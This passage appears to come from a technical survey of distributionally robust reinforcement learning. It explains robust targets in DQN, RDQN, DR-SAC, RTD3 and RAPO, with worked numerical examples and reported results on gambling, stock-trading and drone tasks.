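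Mandal and colleagues tested the tabular version on another small cliff grid, where each command had a 0.1 probability of failing and sending the robot in one of the other three directions. Each run had 60 blocks of 100,000 transitions, and the uncertainty set contained failure probabilities of up to 0.195. The learned Q-values approached the exact robust ones, and final errors were smaller with floors of 0.1 and 0.3 than with a floor of 1. The robust policy kept away from the cliff, but the ordinary policy did better when the failure probability was near its training value. Robust policies are expected to do worse there, though this did not happen in Liang and colleagues' grid. Mandal and colleagues computed the discounted value of each policy exactly, so agents had the same objective in training and in testing.

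### The neural version of the variational target

For continuous states, Mandal and colleagues use the new target in Double DQN, a variant of DQN in which one network selects the next action and the other evaluates it. They represent $\eta$ and $u$ in two ways.

One variant computes $\eta$ and $u$ as linear functions of the 128 outputs of the last hidden layer in the Q-network's fixed copy, with separate weights for each action. The weights for $u$ cannot be negative, which keeps $u$ above the floor. Because the layer does not change within a block, fitting $\eta$ and $u$ remains a concave problem, as in the theory. However, features learned for predicting value may not suit the dual variable or the scale.

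The other variant trains two separate networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 units. One outputs $\eta$, limited to between $-18$ and 18. The other outputs a positive number, and the algorithm adds a floor of 0.001 to it to obtain $u$. This variant is more flexible but gives up concavity, so training may end in a poor solution.

Both variants start from an agent trained for 150,000 steps with ordinary Double DQN. Training then continues for 30 blocks. Each block adds 3,000 transitions to the replay buffer, updates $\eta$ and $u$ 5,000 times, and then updates the Q-network 1,000 times. The Q-updates use a slowly moving average of the parameters for $\eta$ and $u$ instead of their latest values, which smooths out noise from individual batches. On a pendulum whose motor sometimes reverses, both variants did better than ordinary Double DQN at the edge of the uncertainty set.

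The Q-network in this implementation minimises the Huber loss, which could bring back a bias that the formula removes. This loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, and many deep Q-learning programs use it to limit the influence of outliers. But the variational target is correct only on average, and that average depends on rare, very low values such as $-6.71$. If the loss becomes linear at the common threshold of 1, the Q-value in the running example would settle at 9.14, above even the ordinary mean of 9. Mandal and colleagues divide the pendulum's rewards by 100, so most errors there are probably small enough for the quadratic part, and the effect may be slight. The squared loss is safer in tasks where a single step can change the value by much more than the threshold.

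## How does a robust DQN work when the worst case may move to unseen states?

RDQN, the robust version of DQN by Lu and colleagues, uses an uncertainty set based on how far probability moves between states, so its worst case can include next states that the nominal environment never produces. A chi-square method cannot do this on the cart, even with better sampling, because each push leads to exactly one next state and a chi-square set of any radius allows only that state.

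### Reweighting next states or moving them

Chi-square and KL uncertainty sets can only reweight next states that already have positive probability under $P^\circ$, because both divergences depend on the ratio $P(s')/P^\circ(s')$. If $P$ gives some probability to a state where $P^\circ$ gives none, the ratio divides by zero and the divergence is infinite, so no uncertainty set with a finite radius contains $P$.

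A total variation ball allows probability to move to new next states, regardless of how far away they are. Moving 0.1 of the probability to a neighbouring state uses as much of the radius as moving it to the far end of the track.

A transport distance multiplies each piece of probability by the distance it moves. Suppose the cart's pole falls at a lean of 12 degrees, a fall is worth 0 and every smaller lean is worth 90. An early correction leaves the pole at 2 degrees and a late one leaves it at 8. Under each of ordinary Q-learning, chi-square, KL and total variation with a fail state, the two corrections have equal values. With a transport radius of 0.5 degrees, the worst distribution can move 0.05 of the probability to a fall after the early correction, which is 10 degrees away, and 0.125 after the late one, which is 4 degrees away. The early correction is then worth 85.5 and the late one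 78.75, so the agent prefers the early correction.

The example uses only the angle, but the cart's full state also contains a position and two speeds. RDQN uses the Euclidean distance between states, so someone has to decide how many degrees count as much as one metre. Rescaling one measurement changes the uncertainty set.

### The Wasserstein and Sinkhorn distances

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the average distance that probability travels under the cheapest way of turning one into the other:

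$$W(P_1,P_2) = \inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P_1,P_2)} \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\pi}\big[\lVert x-z\rVert\big].$$

The joint distribution $\pi$ is a transport plan. It specifies how much probability goes from each state $x$ to each state $z$, and $\Pi(P_1,P_2)$ contains all plans that start from $P_1$ and end at $P_2$.

In the running example (10 with probability 0.9, 0 with probability 0.1, radius 0.1), the worst-case value depends on the distance between the two next states. If they are 1 apart and no other states exist, the worst distribution has 0.1 of the probability moved from 10 to 0, and the value is 8.0, as with total variation. If they are 0.5 apart, 0.2 can be moved, and the value falls to 7.0.

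This worst case also has a dual with a single variable. Let $U(z) = r(s,a,z) + \gamma\max_b Q(z,b)$ be the reward and discounted future value if the next state is $z$. The worst case is then

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{-\lambda\varepsilon + \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P^\circ_{s,a}}\Big[\min_z\big(U(z)+\lambda\lVert s'-z\rVert\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The dual variable $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of distance. The inner minimum is difficult to compute because it is taken over the whole state space for every nominal next state. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, find that this is manageable only under fairly strict conditions, such as a finite state space or a function with a convenient shape. A Q-network on a continuous state space provides neither in a usable form.

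The Sinkhorn distance adds a term that smooths this search:

$$W_\delta(P_1,P_2) = \inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P_1,P_2)}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\pi}\big[\lVert x-z\rVert\big] + \delta\,H(\pi\mid P_1\otimes\nu)\Big\}.$$

Here $H$ is the KL divergence of the plan $\pi$ from a reference plan that draws every destination from the same distribution $\nu$, the prior measure, whatever the starting state. A plan that concentrates probability on a few points differs greatly from the reference plan, so its penalty is large. The parameter $\delta$ sets the weight of the penalty, and as $\delta$ approaches zero, the robust Bellman operator approaches the Wasserstein one.

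The penalty is never negative, so the Sinkhorn set lies inside the Wasserstein set of the same radius, and raising $\delta$ shrinks the Sinkhorn set. The Sinkhorn distance from a distribution to itself is usually above zero. If $\nu$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $\delta = 0.01$, the minimum distance from a typical nominal distribution to any distribution is about 0.04, and a smaller radius gives an empty set. At $\delta = 0.0001$, this minimum is below 0.001.

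### What the prior measure decides

The worst distribution can only use states that $\nu$ allows. As *A Data-Driven Approach to Robust Hypothesis Testing Using Sinkhorn Uncertainty Sets* (2022) explains, it spreads each nominal point into a density relative to $\nu$, with $\delta$ controlling its smoothness. In RDQN's notation, the density for a nominal next state $s'$ is proportional to

$$\nu(z)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert s'-z\rVert}{\delta}\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{U(z)}{\lambda\delta}\Big).$$

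The first two factors spread the nominal next state over nearby states. The third reweights the resulting distribution towards low values, as the KL worst case does. Because the spreading comes first, the reweighting can favour states that never occur in the nominal environment.

Lu and colleagues show how $\nu$ affects the worst distribution in an artificial task with one action and states between 0 and 1, where high next states are bad. The nominal distribution is a symmetric hump, Beta(2,2), and the radius is 0.5. With a uniform $\nu$ and $\delta = 10$, the worst distribution is almost uniform. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.01 stops it from following $\nu$, and it concentrates on fewer states. They then replace the uniform $\nu$ with Beta(1,5), which exceeds 0.9 once in 100,000 draws, compared with once in ten for the uniform. The worst distribution is then wrong even at low $\delta$, because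 the samples rarely include the harmful high states.

### One RDQN update

With the Sinkhorn distance, an average over $\nu$ takes the place of the inner minimum, and the worst case becomes

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\bigg\{-\lambda\varepsilon - \lambda\delta\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P^\circ_{s,a}}\bigg[\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\nu}\exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{U(z)+\lambda\lVert s'-z\rVert}{\lambda\delta}\Big)\bigg]\bigg\}.$$

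The agent fills a replay buffer as in DQN. In the revised version of the paper, one update then takes these steps:

1. Draw a batch of transitions $(s_i,a_i,s'_i)$ from the buffer, each with the multiplier $\lambda_i$ from the last time the algorithm used it.
2. Generate $N$ candidate next states $z_{ij}$ for each transition, with weights $w_{ij}$ that correct for any difference between the way they were drawn and $\nu$.
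3. Compute $U(z_{ij})$ for every candidate from the reward function and the target network.
4. Compute
$$\bar\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon + \delta\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,e^{-\lVert s'_i-z_{ij}\rVert/\delta}\Big)$$
and leave out the transition if the result is not positive.
5. For each remaining transition, find the $\lambda_i$ that maximises
$$-\lambda\varepsilon - \lambda\delta\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j} w_{ij}\exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{U(z_{ij})+\lambda\lVert s'_i-z_{ij}\rVert}{\lambda\delta}\Big)\Big).$$
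The maximum is the target $y_i$. Store $\lambda_i$ for next time.
6. Take a gradient step on the average of $\big(y_i - Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)\big)^2$.

For example, let the radius be 0.1 and $\delta = 0.01$, and suppose there are only three candidates, with equal weights. One is the observed next state, worth 10. Another lies 0.1 away and is worth 8, and the last lies 1 away and is worth 0. Moving to the near candidate lowers the value by 20 points per unit of distance, while moving to the far one lowers it by 10, so in the worst distribution probability moves to the near one. Without the entropy term, all the probability would move there, and the target would be 8.0. With the term, the best multiplier is about 16.1 and 92% of the probability moves, which gives a target of 8.16, compared with 10 for DQN.

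Step 5 uses Newton's method, which chooses each step from the slope and curvature of the objective. The slope is the Sinkhorn cost of the worst distribution at the current $\lambda$ minus the radius. In the example, this cost is 0.111 at $\lambda = 10$, which is above the radius, so $\lambda$ has to rise. At $\lambda = 20$ the cost is 0.054, which is below the radius, so $\lambda$ has to fall. The objective is concave in $\lambda$, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. The first version of the paper, from July 2025, used gradient ascent instead and described this search as the most computationally demanding part of the algorithm.

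The feasibility check in step 4 measures how much of the radius remains after the unavoidable entropy penalty. In the example, the penalty takes up 0.011 and leaves 0.089. A radius of 0.01 would be smaller than the penalty, so the objective would grow without limit as $\lambda$ rises. Lu and colleagues first check a large sample of transitions and train only if more than 99.5% pass. They warn that leaving out the failing transitions biases the result if those with bad outcomes fail more often. This could well happen, since the check tends to fail for unusual next states with little of $\nu$'s mass nearby.

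### Candidates, rewards and other practical demands

Drawing candidates directly from $\nu$ wastes most of them when $\delta$ is small. If $\nu$ is a bell curve of daily stock returns with a standard deviation of 1%, and $\delta$ is 0.00005, fewer than one in a hundred draws lands within $\delta$ of a typical observed return. The trading experiments therefore combine fixed candidates that cover the bulk of $\nu$ with local candidates close to each observed next state. One of the two tasks also adds candidates in the tails.

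RDQN needs the reward at every candidate state, including states the agent has never entered, but the replay buffer holds only the reward for the transition that occurred. In trading, the reward can be calculated from the portfolio and the price change, and in CartPole each step earns one point. If the reward comes from a sensor or a human rating, the designer would have to fit a model of it, and the worst case would then shift toward candidates whose reward the model underestimates. The worst case may also reflect errors in the Q-values at candidates far from visited states, because the Q-network has trained only on visited states.

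The method also needs a sensible $\nu$ that covers the harmful states that could really occur. The candidates should be possible next states. In a trading task whose state includes the last 60 daily returns, a candidate that changed yesterday's return would be meaningless. Lu and colleagues avoid this by placing the uncertainty set around the next return alone and computing the rest of the next state from it.

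### A solve per transition instead of a dual network

RDQN has no dual network. Where RFQI and DDRQ train one, RDQN solves a fresh one-dimensional problem for each transition in the batch.

Evaluating the candidates is probably most of the extra work. With a batch of 128 transitions and 200 candidates each, the target network has to score 25,600 states, compared with 128 in DQN. These scores do not depend on $\lambda$, so the Newton steps reuse them, and a stored multiplier stays close to the best one as long as the target network changes little. Lu and colleagues give no running times, so it is unclear how much slower the method is in practice.

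A dual network needs one evaluation per transition and its own training step. It can be inaccurate or lag behind the Q-network, whereas a Newton solve is accurate for the current transition. However, a dual network necessarily gives the same output for every next state that can follow a given state and action, as the exact formula requires.

### Why the one-sample target is too high

The exact dual uses one $\lambda$ for all the next states of a state-action pair. RDQN maximizes over $\lambda$ separately for each transition, using only the one next state observed. The average of these separate maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the average, so RDQN's targets are too high on average, and the agent is less cautious than the radius implies.

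In the running example, suppose the two next states are a distance of 1 apart and $\delta$ is close to zero. After a good outcome, the solve moves 0.1 of the probability to the bad state and returns 9. After a bad outcome, no worse state is within reach, so it returns 0. The targets average $0.9\times 9 = 8.1$, compared with 8.0 for the exact worst case and 9 for ordinary Q-learning.

The exact set limits the average distance over all next states, so the worst-case distribution can use all of the allowed movement on good outcomes. Solving separately gives each next state its own limit, so the movement allowed for bad outcomes cannot be used on good ones. If both outcomes had a probability of 0.5, the exact value would be 4.0, RDQN's value 4.5 and the ordinary value 5.0, so RDQN would apply only half of the intended caution. The bias disappears when the same multiplier on the distance limit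 is optimal for every next state, for example when the value falls at the same rate everywhere.

Even with a single sample, RDQN's target stays more conservative than DQN's because the worst case can move that sample to a different state. The plug-in estimator for chi-square or KL can't move samples, so its target equals DQN's when there is only one.

Neither drawing more candidates nor averaging more one-sample targets removes this bias. Lu and colleagues include a separate term for it in their error bound. They suggest either solving for one multiplier over several next states from the same state and action, which requires a simulator, or learning a multiplier for each state-action pair through repeated updates. The second remedy would work with single transitions, because the Sinkhorn dual is a plain average over nominal next states once $\lambda$ is fixed. A dual network could learn $\lambda$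 in a continuous state space, and its errors would make the targets too low on average instead of too high.

The candidates add a smaller bias in the same direction, since the formula takes the logarithm of a sampled average. Wang, Gao and Xie note that this structure makes unbiased gradients hard to obtain. But RDQN can reduce the bias by using more candidates, which requires no interaction with the environment.

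### A gambling game with five observations

Lu and colleagues test their methods on a gambling game and two trading tasks. They do not test them on a standard control task such as CartPole, where letting the worst case move the next state should in theory help most.

In the game, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent bets that the next number will be higher or lower, or sits out. It wins or loses the difference between the two numbers, with losses multiplied by 5. Each bet also shifts the distribution of the next number against the agent. The agent is given this rule but not the underlying Beta distribution, which it estimates from five samples. It trains in the nominal environment defined by that estimate and is tested on the true distribution. Lu and colleagues repeated the game 100 times with new samples and tested each agent for a million steps. A policy with access to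 the true distribution earns about 0.073 per step.

| Agent | $\varepsilon$ | $\delta$ | Mean reward per step | 5% quantile | Median | Worst game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | – | – | 0.032 | −0.110 | 0.062 | −0.199 |
| RDQN | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.031 | −0.076 | 0.051 | −0.105 |
| RDQN | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.047 | 0.015 | 0.049 | −0.021 |
| RDQN | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.041 | −0.034 | 0.055 | −0.076 |
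| RDQN | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.025 | 0.000 |

At a radius of 0.1 and the lower $\delta$, RDQN's mean reward is about 50% higher than DQN's, but its median is lower. DQN does better in a typical game, while RDQN avoids the heavy losses that occur when the five samples mislead the agent. At a radius of 0.2, RDQN never loses money on average in any game but earns little, which suggests that it mostly sits out. In the nominal environment, DQN scores higher than RDQN (0.077 against 0.058).

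The mean scores of DQN and the best RDQN agent differ by a little over two standard errors if the two sets of games are treated as independent. That agent is also the best of four settings, all measured on the true distribution, which a designer could not know in advance. The improvement in the worst games is much larger and more convincing.

RDQN's advantage over DQN depends on the penalty for losses. When wins and losses count equally, DQN earns 0.101 and RDQN earns 0.091, and RDQN is behind at every reported quantile. With a penalty factor of 10, DQN loses 0.009 per step on average, while RDQN earns 0.031.

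Raising $\delta$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 made the bad games worse. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the uniform prior, which does not match the true distribution, but the shrinking of the uncertainty set could also explain it. At $\delta = 0.01$ the unavoidable penalty takes up about 0.04 of the radius, leaving 0.06. Consistent with this, the 5% quantile falls between the results for radii of 0.05 and 0.1 at the lower $\delta$. Separating the two effects would require changing $\delta$ while holding the remaining radius fixed. *Non-Convex Robust Hypothesis Testing using Sinkhorn Uncertainty Sets* (2024) similarly tends to tune the radius that appears in the dual instead of the original one.

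### Trading the S&P 500

In the first trading task, the agent chooses each day how much of its portfolio to hold in the S&P 500 index, from 100% long to 100% short in steps of 25 percentage points. A short position gains when the index falls. The reward is the portfolio's log return after a trading cost of 0.05%. The nominal environment is a generative model fitted to past prices, and the test uses the real index from 2021 to 2025. DQN and RDQN use the same code and five random seeds, and differ only in the target.

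| Policy | $\varepsilon$ | $\delta$ | Yearly return, simulator | Yearly return, real | Volatility, real | Largest drop, real | Sharpe ratio, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | – | – | 10.1% | 12.3% | 17.0% | 25.4% | 0.585 |
| DQN | – | – | 23.1% | 7.9% | 14.6% | 17.7% | 0.367 |
| RDQN | 0.002 | 0.00005 | 16.7% | 7.9% | 10.9% | 11.7% | 0.507 |
| RDQN | 0.003 | 0.00005 | 13.8% | 6.8% | 8.7% | 10.8% | 0.516 |
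| RDQN | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 19.1% | 6.5% | 11.2% | 15.0% | 0.362 |
| RDQN | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 13.1% | 6.2% | 9.3% | 11.4% | 0.414 |
| RDQN | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 15.4% | 6.7% | 9.8% | 11.8% | 0.444 |

DQN exploits patterns in the simulator that do not carry over to the market, and its return falls by two thirds. The robust agents lose less of their return and have smaller drops in wealth. Four of the five robust agents have a higher Sharpe ratio (return above the interest rate per unit of volatility) than DQN.

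None of the agents matches the index. The simulator's index grew more slowly than the real one in the test period, and Lu and colleagues point out that robustness cannot correct for a market that does better than expected. The Sharpe ratios imply that an investor who kept about half the money in the index and half in cash would have had the same volatility as the best robust agent and earned roughly half a percentage point more per year, though with a slightly larger drop. The ranking of the agents is also uncertain, because five years of one price history leave a standard error of about 0.45 on any single Sharpe ratio. Two agents that trade the same index share much of this error, but differences of 0.15 are still weak evidence.

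Lu and colleagues also measured the one-sample bias for one trained agent, with a radius of 0.002 and $\delta = 0.00005$. They picked seven states, drew 8,192 next returns in each, and compared separate multipliers with a shared one. The robust penalty is the amount by which the robust target lies below the ordinary one. The bias offset at most 0.42% of this penalty for a fully long position, between 2.2% and 16.2% for a fully short position, and up to 26% for an all-cash position, where the penalty is tiny. The agent preferred the fully long position in four of the seven states, so the bias did little harm in most of them. This result may not hold for other tasks, because it depends on how unevenly the value falls around the possible next states.

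In the same measurements, a fully long position loses about 0.2% to the worst case on a quiet day, which is roughly the radius, and a fully short one loses about 0.77%. The short position probably loses more because the upper limit of $\nu$ lets the index rise by up to 95% in a day. Such a rise would leave a fully short portfolio with a twentieth of its value, a log return of about −3, so the worst distribution can cause the 0.77% loss by moving only 0.3% of the probability. With an upper limit of 50%, similar arithmetic gives a penalty less than half as large. Lu and colleagues chose the limit to keep rewards bounded, as their theory requires, but it also determines how strongly the agent avoids short positions.

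Methods of this kind commonly require bounded rewards. In *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang (2025) notes that analyses of dual methods often assume a bounded loss and that these methods yield the worst distribution only indirectly. Wang's alternative searches over distributions directly and returns the worst one along with the decision, so a designer could see whether it consists of plausible market days or near-doublings.

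### Five stocks

In the other trading task, the agent divides a portfolio among Ford, Johnson & Johnson, JPMorgan Chase, Coca-Cola and Walmart, without short positions. The portfolio weights are continuous, so Lu and colleagues apply the robust target to TD3, an existing method for continuous actions, and call the result RTD3. They trained it on a simulator fitted to prices up to June 2021 and tested it on the next five years. The table shows two of the six robust settings, including the one with the best results on real data.

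| Policy | $\varepsilon$ | $\delta$ | Yearly return, simulator | Yearly return, real | Largest drop, real | Sharpe ratio, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, rebalanced daily | – | – | 9.6% | 14.6% | 23.5% | 0.796 |
| TD3 | – | – | 19.2% | 6.6% | 23.4% | 0.231 |
| RTD3 | 0.002 | 0.00005 | 23.3% | 5.1% | 27.9% | 0.161 |
| RTD3 | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 9.9% | 12.4% | 26.0% | 0.638 |

With a small radius, the robust agent did better than TD3 in the simulator but worse in the market. With a large radius, it earned little more than an equal-weight portfolio in the simulator but almost twice as much as TD3 in the market. A designer who chose the radius by simulator returns would therefore have picked one of the worst settings for the market.

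The successful agent always held all five stocks, while TD3 often put most of the money into one. Daily rebalancing to equal weights spreads the risk without any training, and its return was higher and its largest drop smaller than those of every robust agent.

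## How does the method extend to continuous actions and to several agents?

Almost every robust target so far contains the value of the next state, $V(s') = \max_b Q(s',b)$. When the cart has two possible pushes, DQN finds this maximum by comparing two outputs of the Q-network. If the agent can choose any force between two limits, the network can't have a separate output for each action. It has to take the action as a second input and return a single number. Finding the best action then requires a search, which can end in a local maximum, and the learner must repeat it for every next state in every batch.

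Restricting actions to a grid avoids the search, but the number of grid points grows quickly. A portfolio fully invested in five stocks has 1,001 possible allocations in steps of 10 percentage points and 10,626 in steps of 5. Lu and colleagues bound the error that a grid introduces, but the number of points still limits grids to actions with few dimensions.

Actor-critic methods train a second network, the actor, to choose the action. The Q-network becomes the critic, and training shifts the actor's output toward actions with higher Q-values. The target uses the actor's choice $\pi(s')$ instead of maximizing over actions, so the next state is worth $Q(s',\pi(s'))$. The critic therefore learns the value of the current policy, not the best one. Training approaches the best policy by alternating between evaluating the current policy and improving it, which is called policy iteration.

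### Robust soft policy iteration

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, add a KL worst case to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method for continuous actions. SAC's actor outputs a probability distribution over actions, and the agent earns a bonus for keeping this distribution random. The value of a state is

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)\big],$$

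where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy for a given Q-function chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. With two actions worth 7 and 6, it takes the better one 73% of the time at $\alpha = 1$ and more than 99.9% of the time at $\alpha = 0.12$, the starting value in Cui's tests.

Robust evaluation of a fixed policy repeats the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}[r] + \gamma\max_{\beta\ge 0}\Big\{-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P^\circ_{s,a}}\big[e^{-V(s')/\beta}\big] - \beta\rho\Big\}.$$

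This is the KL dual from the tabular methods, applied to a value that includes the bonus. The dual variable is now written $\beta$ because $\alpha$ usually denotes the bonus weight. The update is a contraction, so repeating it converges to the policy's robust Q-function.

The improvement step is the same as in SAC, except that it uses the robust Q-function. It still works because raising the value of every next state cannot lower the average under any distribution in the uncertainty set, so it cannot lower the minimum of those averages either. When both policies are scored with the old Q-function, the new policy has at least as high a value as the old one in every state. Repeatedly evaluating the new policy therefore cannot lower the robust value of any state or action.

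Cui and colleagues prove that the alternation converges to the best robust policy when the number of actions is finite, a condition that keeps the bonus bounded. Their algorithm for continuous actions follows the same steps, but the proof does not cover it. SAC has the same limitation.

### Why the KL term needs a generative model

Like RFQI, DR-SAC swaps the order of the maximum and the average and trains a dual network $g(s,a)$, here to output $\beta$. The output can be limited to the range from 0 to the highest possible value divided by $\rho$, because a larger $\beta$ would make the formula negative, and the worst case over non-negative values cannot be negative. In the running example (10 with probability 0.9, 0 with probability 0.1, radius $\rho = 0.1$), the upper limit is 100 and the best $\beta$ is 8.81.

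Recorded data alone cannot train this network. As in the tabular case, the KL formula with a single observed next state is largest at $\beta = 0$, so the network would learn to output 0 everywhere and DR-SAC would become ordinary SAC. Unlike DDRQ's chi-square dual, the KL dual loses all robustness when a network learns it from single transitions.

Cui and colleagues therefore generate extra next states with a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder network compresses a recorded transition $(s,a,s')$ into a few random numbers, and its decoder network reconstructs $s'$ from these numbers, $s$ and $a$. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps the distribution of the random numbers close to a standard bell curve. After training, the learner draws new numbers from that curve and decodes them into as many possible next states as it needs.

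The average inside the logarithm now comes from several next states for the same state and action. Some upward bias remains because the number of samples is finite. In the running example, with a perfect generative model and eight samples, the target averages about 7.6 instead of the correct 7.43.

How much robustness DR-SAC can learn also depends on the generative model. Transitions are deterministic in both the cart task and Pendulum, where a motor swings up a rod. A perfect generative model would decode every draw for a given state and action into the same next state, and DR-SAC would again match SAC. Any protection from the KL term in these tasks must therefore come from errors in the generated states. Such errors could be useful if they are larger where the dynamics are hard to predict, but the radius would then limit the reweighting of the model's errors rather than of real transitions.

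Cui and colleagues tried other generative models on Pendulum and the cart. Diffusion models gave comparable robustness on Pendulum but took at least 4.5 times as long to train. Normalising flows gave unstable results on Pendulum even without a perturbation.

### The DR-SAC training loop

DR-SAC learns from a fixed dataset. Cui and colleagues recorded a million transitions per task with a trained policy that took random actions 30% or 50% of the time. Each pass through the loop uses a batch of 256 and takes these steps:

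1. Update the VAE on the recorded transitions.
2. Generate several next states for each state and action in the batch.
3. Take a few gradient steps on the dual network to raise the average of the KL formula over the batch.
4. Fit a separate value network $V(s)$ to the critics' estimates plus the bonus for randomness.
5. Fit each critic to the reward plus the discounted KL worst case, computed from the generated next states and the dual network's output.
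6. Update the actor, adjust $\alpha$, and move the target copies slightly towards the current networks.

To avoid overrating actions missing from the data, DR-SAC trains two to five critics and uses the lowest estimate to update the value network and the actor. RFQI instead restricts the choice of actions. Many later versions of SAC drop the separate value network, but Cui and colleagues kept it because, without it, SAC became unstable on data collected by a different algorithm.

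The dual network accounts for most of the time savings. With it, 10,000 training steps on Pendulum took 4.7 minutes, while a version that solved for each $\beta$ separately took 260 minutes for 8,000 steps. SAC took 1.7 minutes for 10,000 steps. DR-SAC also trained faster than RFQI, taking 36 minutes instead of 238 on LunarLander, because it needs five gradient steps on the dual network per update and RFQI uses 1,000. RFQI's performance dropped sharply with fewer steps.

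Cui and colleagues attribute this difference to the structure of the loss, and the running example supports their explanation. A dual variable that is 20% too low reduces the KL target by about 0.06, from 7.43 to 7.37. A total variation cap that is 20% too low reduces the target by 1.6, from 8.0 to 6.4. RFQI's dual network therefore has to be much more accurate.

### The Sinkhorn target with twin critics

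RTD3, which Lu and colleagues used for the five-stock portfolio, puts the Sinkhorn target into TD3. TD3 has an actor that outputs one definite action per state and two critics that estimate the value of actions. It builds its targets from the lower of the two estimates, because training an actor to maximize estimated value tends to favor actions whose value is overestimated.

RDQN scores each candidate next state $z$ by the reward for reaching it plus $\gamma\max_b Q(z,b)$. RTD3 replaces the second term with $\gamma\,Q(z,\pi(z))$, the discounted value of the action the actor would take in $z$. The search for the worst distribution then uses these scores in the same way as before.

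Using an actor saves a great deal of computation, because it supplies an action for each state in one evaluation, while finding the best continuous action would take a separate search for every candidate in the batch. The critic must describe the actor's own policy, since its slope should show which change in the action would improve that policy's worst case.

As a result, the worst case depends on the actor's current weaknesses. Suppose a candidate state is worth 9 with the best action but only 4 with the actor's current action. RTD3 may move probability to this state, although it would do little harm under a better policy. Once the actor learns a better action there, the state's value rises and the worst case shifts to other states. If the actor keeps choosing a poor action, the targets stay lower than those of the best robust policy.

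RTD3 can therefore be too cautious for a reason unrelated to the radius. If it solves for a separate multiplier at each transition, it also has RDQN's upward bias. The two errors have opposite signs but need not cancel.

### An adversarial network that outputs a temperature

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) also uses the KL dual, but its method, RAPO, takes next states from several copies of a simulator with different physical settings, such as mass and friction. RAPO builds on PPO, an actor-critic method that learns from fresh experience and changes the policy in small steps.

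The copies solve the problem that DR-SAC has with deterministic tasks. A cart with a strong motor and one with a weak motor reach different next states after the same command, so the KL worst case can give more weight to the worse state. The designer chose the physical differences that produce this spread, but the worst case cannot include a next state that no copy produces.

RAPO's auxiliary network, AdvNet, takes a state and optionally an action, and outputs $\eta = 1/\beta$, the inverse of the dual variable in DR-SAC. Despite its name, it does not output a disturbance. It learns from the critic's values for a sample of next states. In the running example, it should output about 0.11. In the pseudocode, the agent gathers experience in the nominal environment and AdvNet affects only the critic's targets, although the paper describes AdvNet as steering rollouts towards bad outcomes.

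The printed loss for AdvNet trains the network to minimize the target, with a penalty if the KL divergence exceeds the radius, but the dual formula takes a maximum over $\eta$. Minimizing would be right for an adversary that chooses a distribution. In the example, lowering $\eta$ from 0.11 to 0.01 reduces the target from 7.43 to about $-1$, which is below any value that could occur, and the penalty does not prevent this. The pseudocode also contains a bisection that adjusts AdvNet's output to the KL limit. If the bisection always finds the $\eta$ at which the divergence equals the radius, the targets are correct, but AdvNet contributes little because the bisection determines them.

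Kim and Sreenath nevertheless found that removing AdvNet made the agents less robust. Without AdvNet, they solved for $\eta$ directly but stopped after a limited number of iterations, and they attribute the weaker results to this limit. The comparison therefore does not show that a learned $\eta$ is better than an accurate one.

RAPO also changes how often it samples from each copy of the simulator. It scores each copy by the average critic value of the next states it produces, then shifts sampling weight towards low-scoring copies until the weights reach a separate KL limit. With two equally likely copies and a limit of 0.1, the worse copy's share rises from 50% to 72%. Because each weight applies to a whole simulator, this step preserves the dependence between transitions, which rectangular sets lose.

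In simulation, Kim and Sreenath tested a small drone guiding a hanging load along a path, with load and cable values twice the largest used in training. RAPO had an average error of 9.4 cm and did not crash. PPO trained on randomly varied simulators had an error of 14.6 cm and crashed in 12% of episodes. The reported crash rates are rough at best, since 12% of the 20 episodes the paper mentions would be 2.4 crashes.

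### Uncertainty sets with a simple worst case

A designer can avoid the auxiliary network by choosing a set whose worst case has a formula. Zhou and colleagues took this approach in their 2023 natural actor-critic method.

Formulas of this kind are easiest to see when the critic is a weighted sum of fixed features, $V(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$. Let the set contain the distributions that move the average feature vector by at most $\rho$. The most harmful move points directly against the weights, so the worst case is

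$$\mathbb{E}_{P^\circ}[V(s')] - \rho\,\lVert w\rVert,$$

provided that some distribution over next states produces this move. With weights 3 and 4 and a radius of 0.1, the deduction is 0.5. The expectation enters linearly, so one observed next state gives an unbiased target, and the formula works in a deterministic simulator.

If the radius is the same for every state and action, so is the deduction. An exact calculation would then lower all Q-values equally and leave the ranking of actions unchanged. The method can favour safer actions only if the radius varies between states and actions, or if the deduction changes how the critic trains.

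Another simple estimate takes the lowest value among several sampled next states. Kim and Sreenath calculate that putting all probability on the lowest of $m$ equally likely samples requires a KL radius of $\log m$, which is about 2.8 for 16 samples. At a radius of 0.1, this estimate would be far too cautious. They also object that methods that evaluate only sampled candidates, among which they include Zhou's, can miss the true worst distribution if it lies between the candidates.

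### Splitting a team's worst case

When several agents work together, even a finite set of actions can be too large for DQN to maximize over. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. Each agent may also observe only part of the environment and be unable to communicate with the others about their planned actions.

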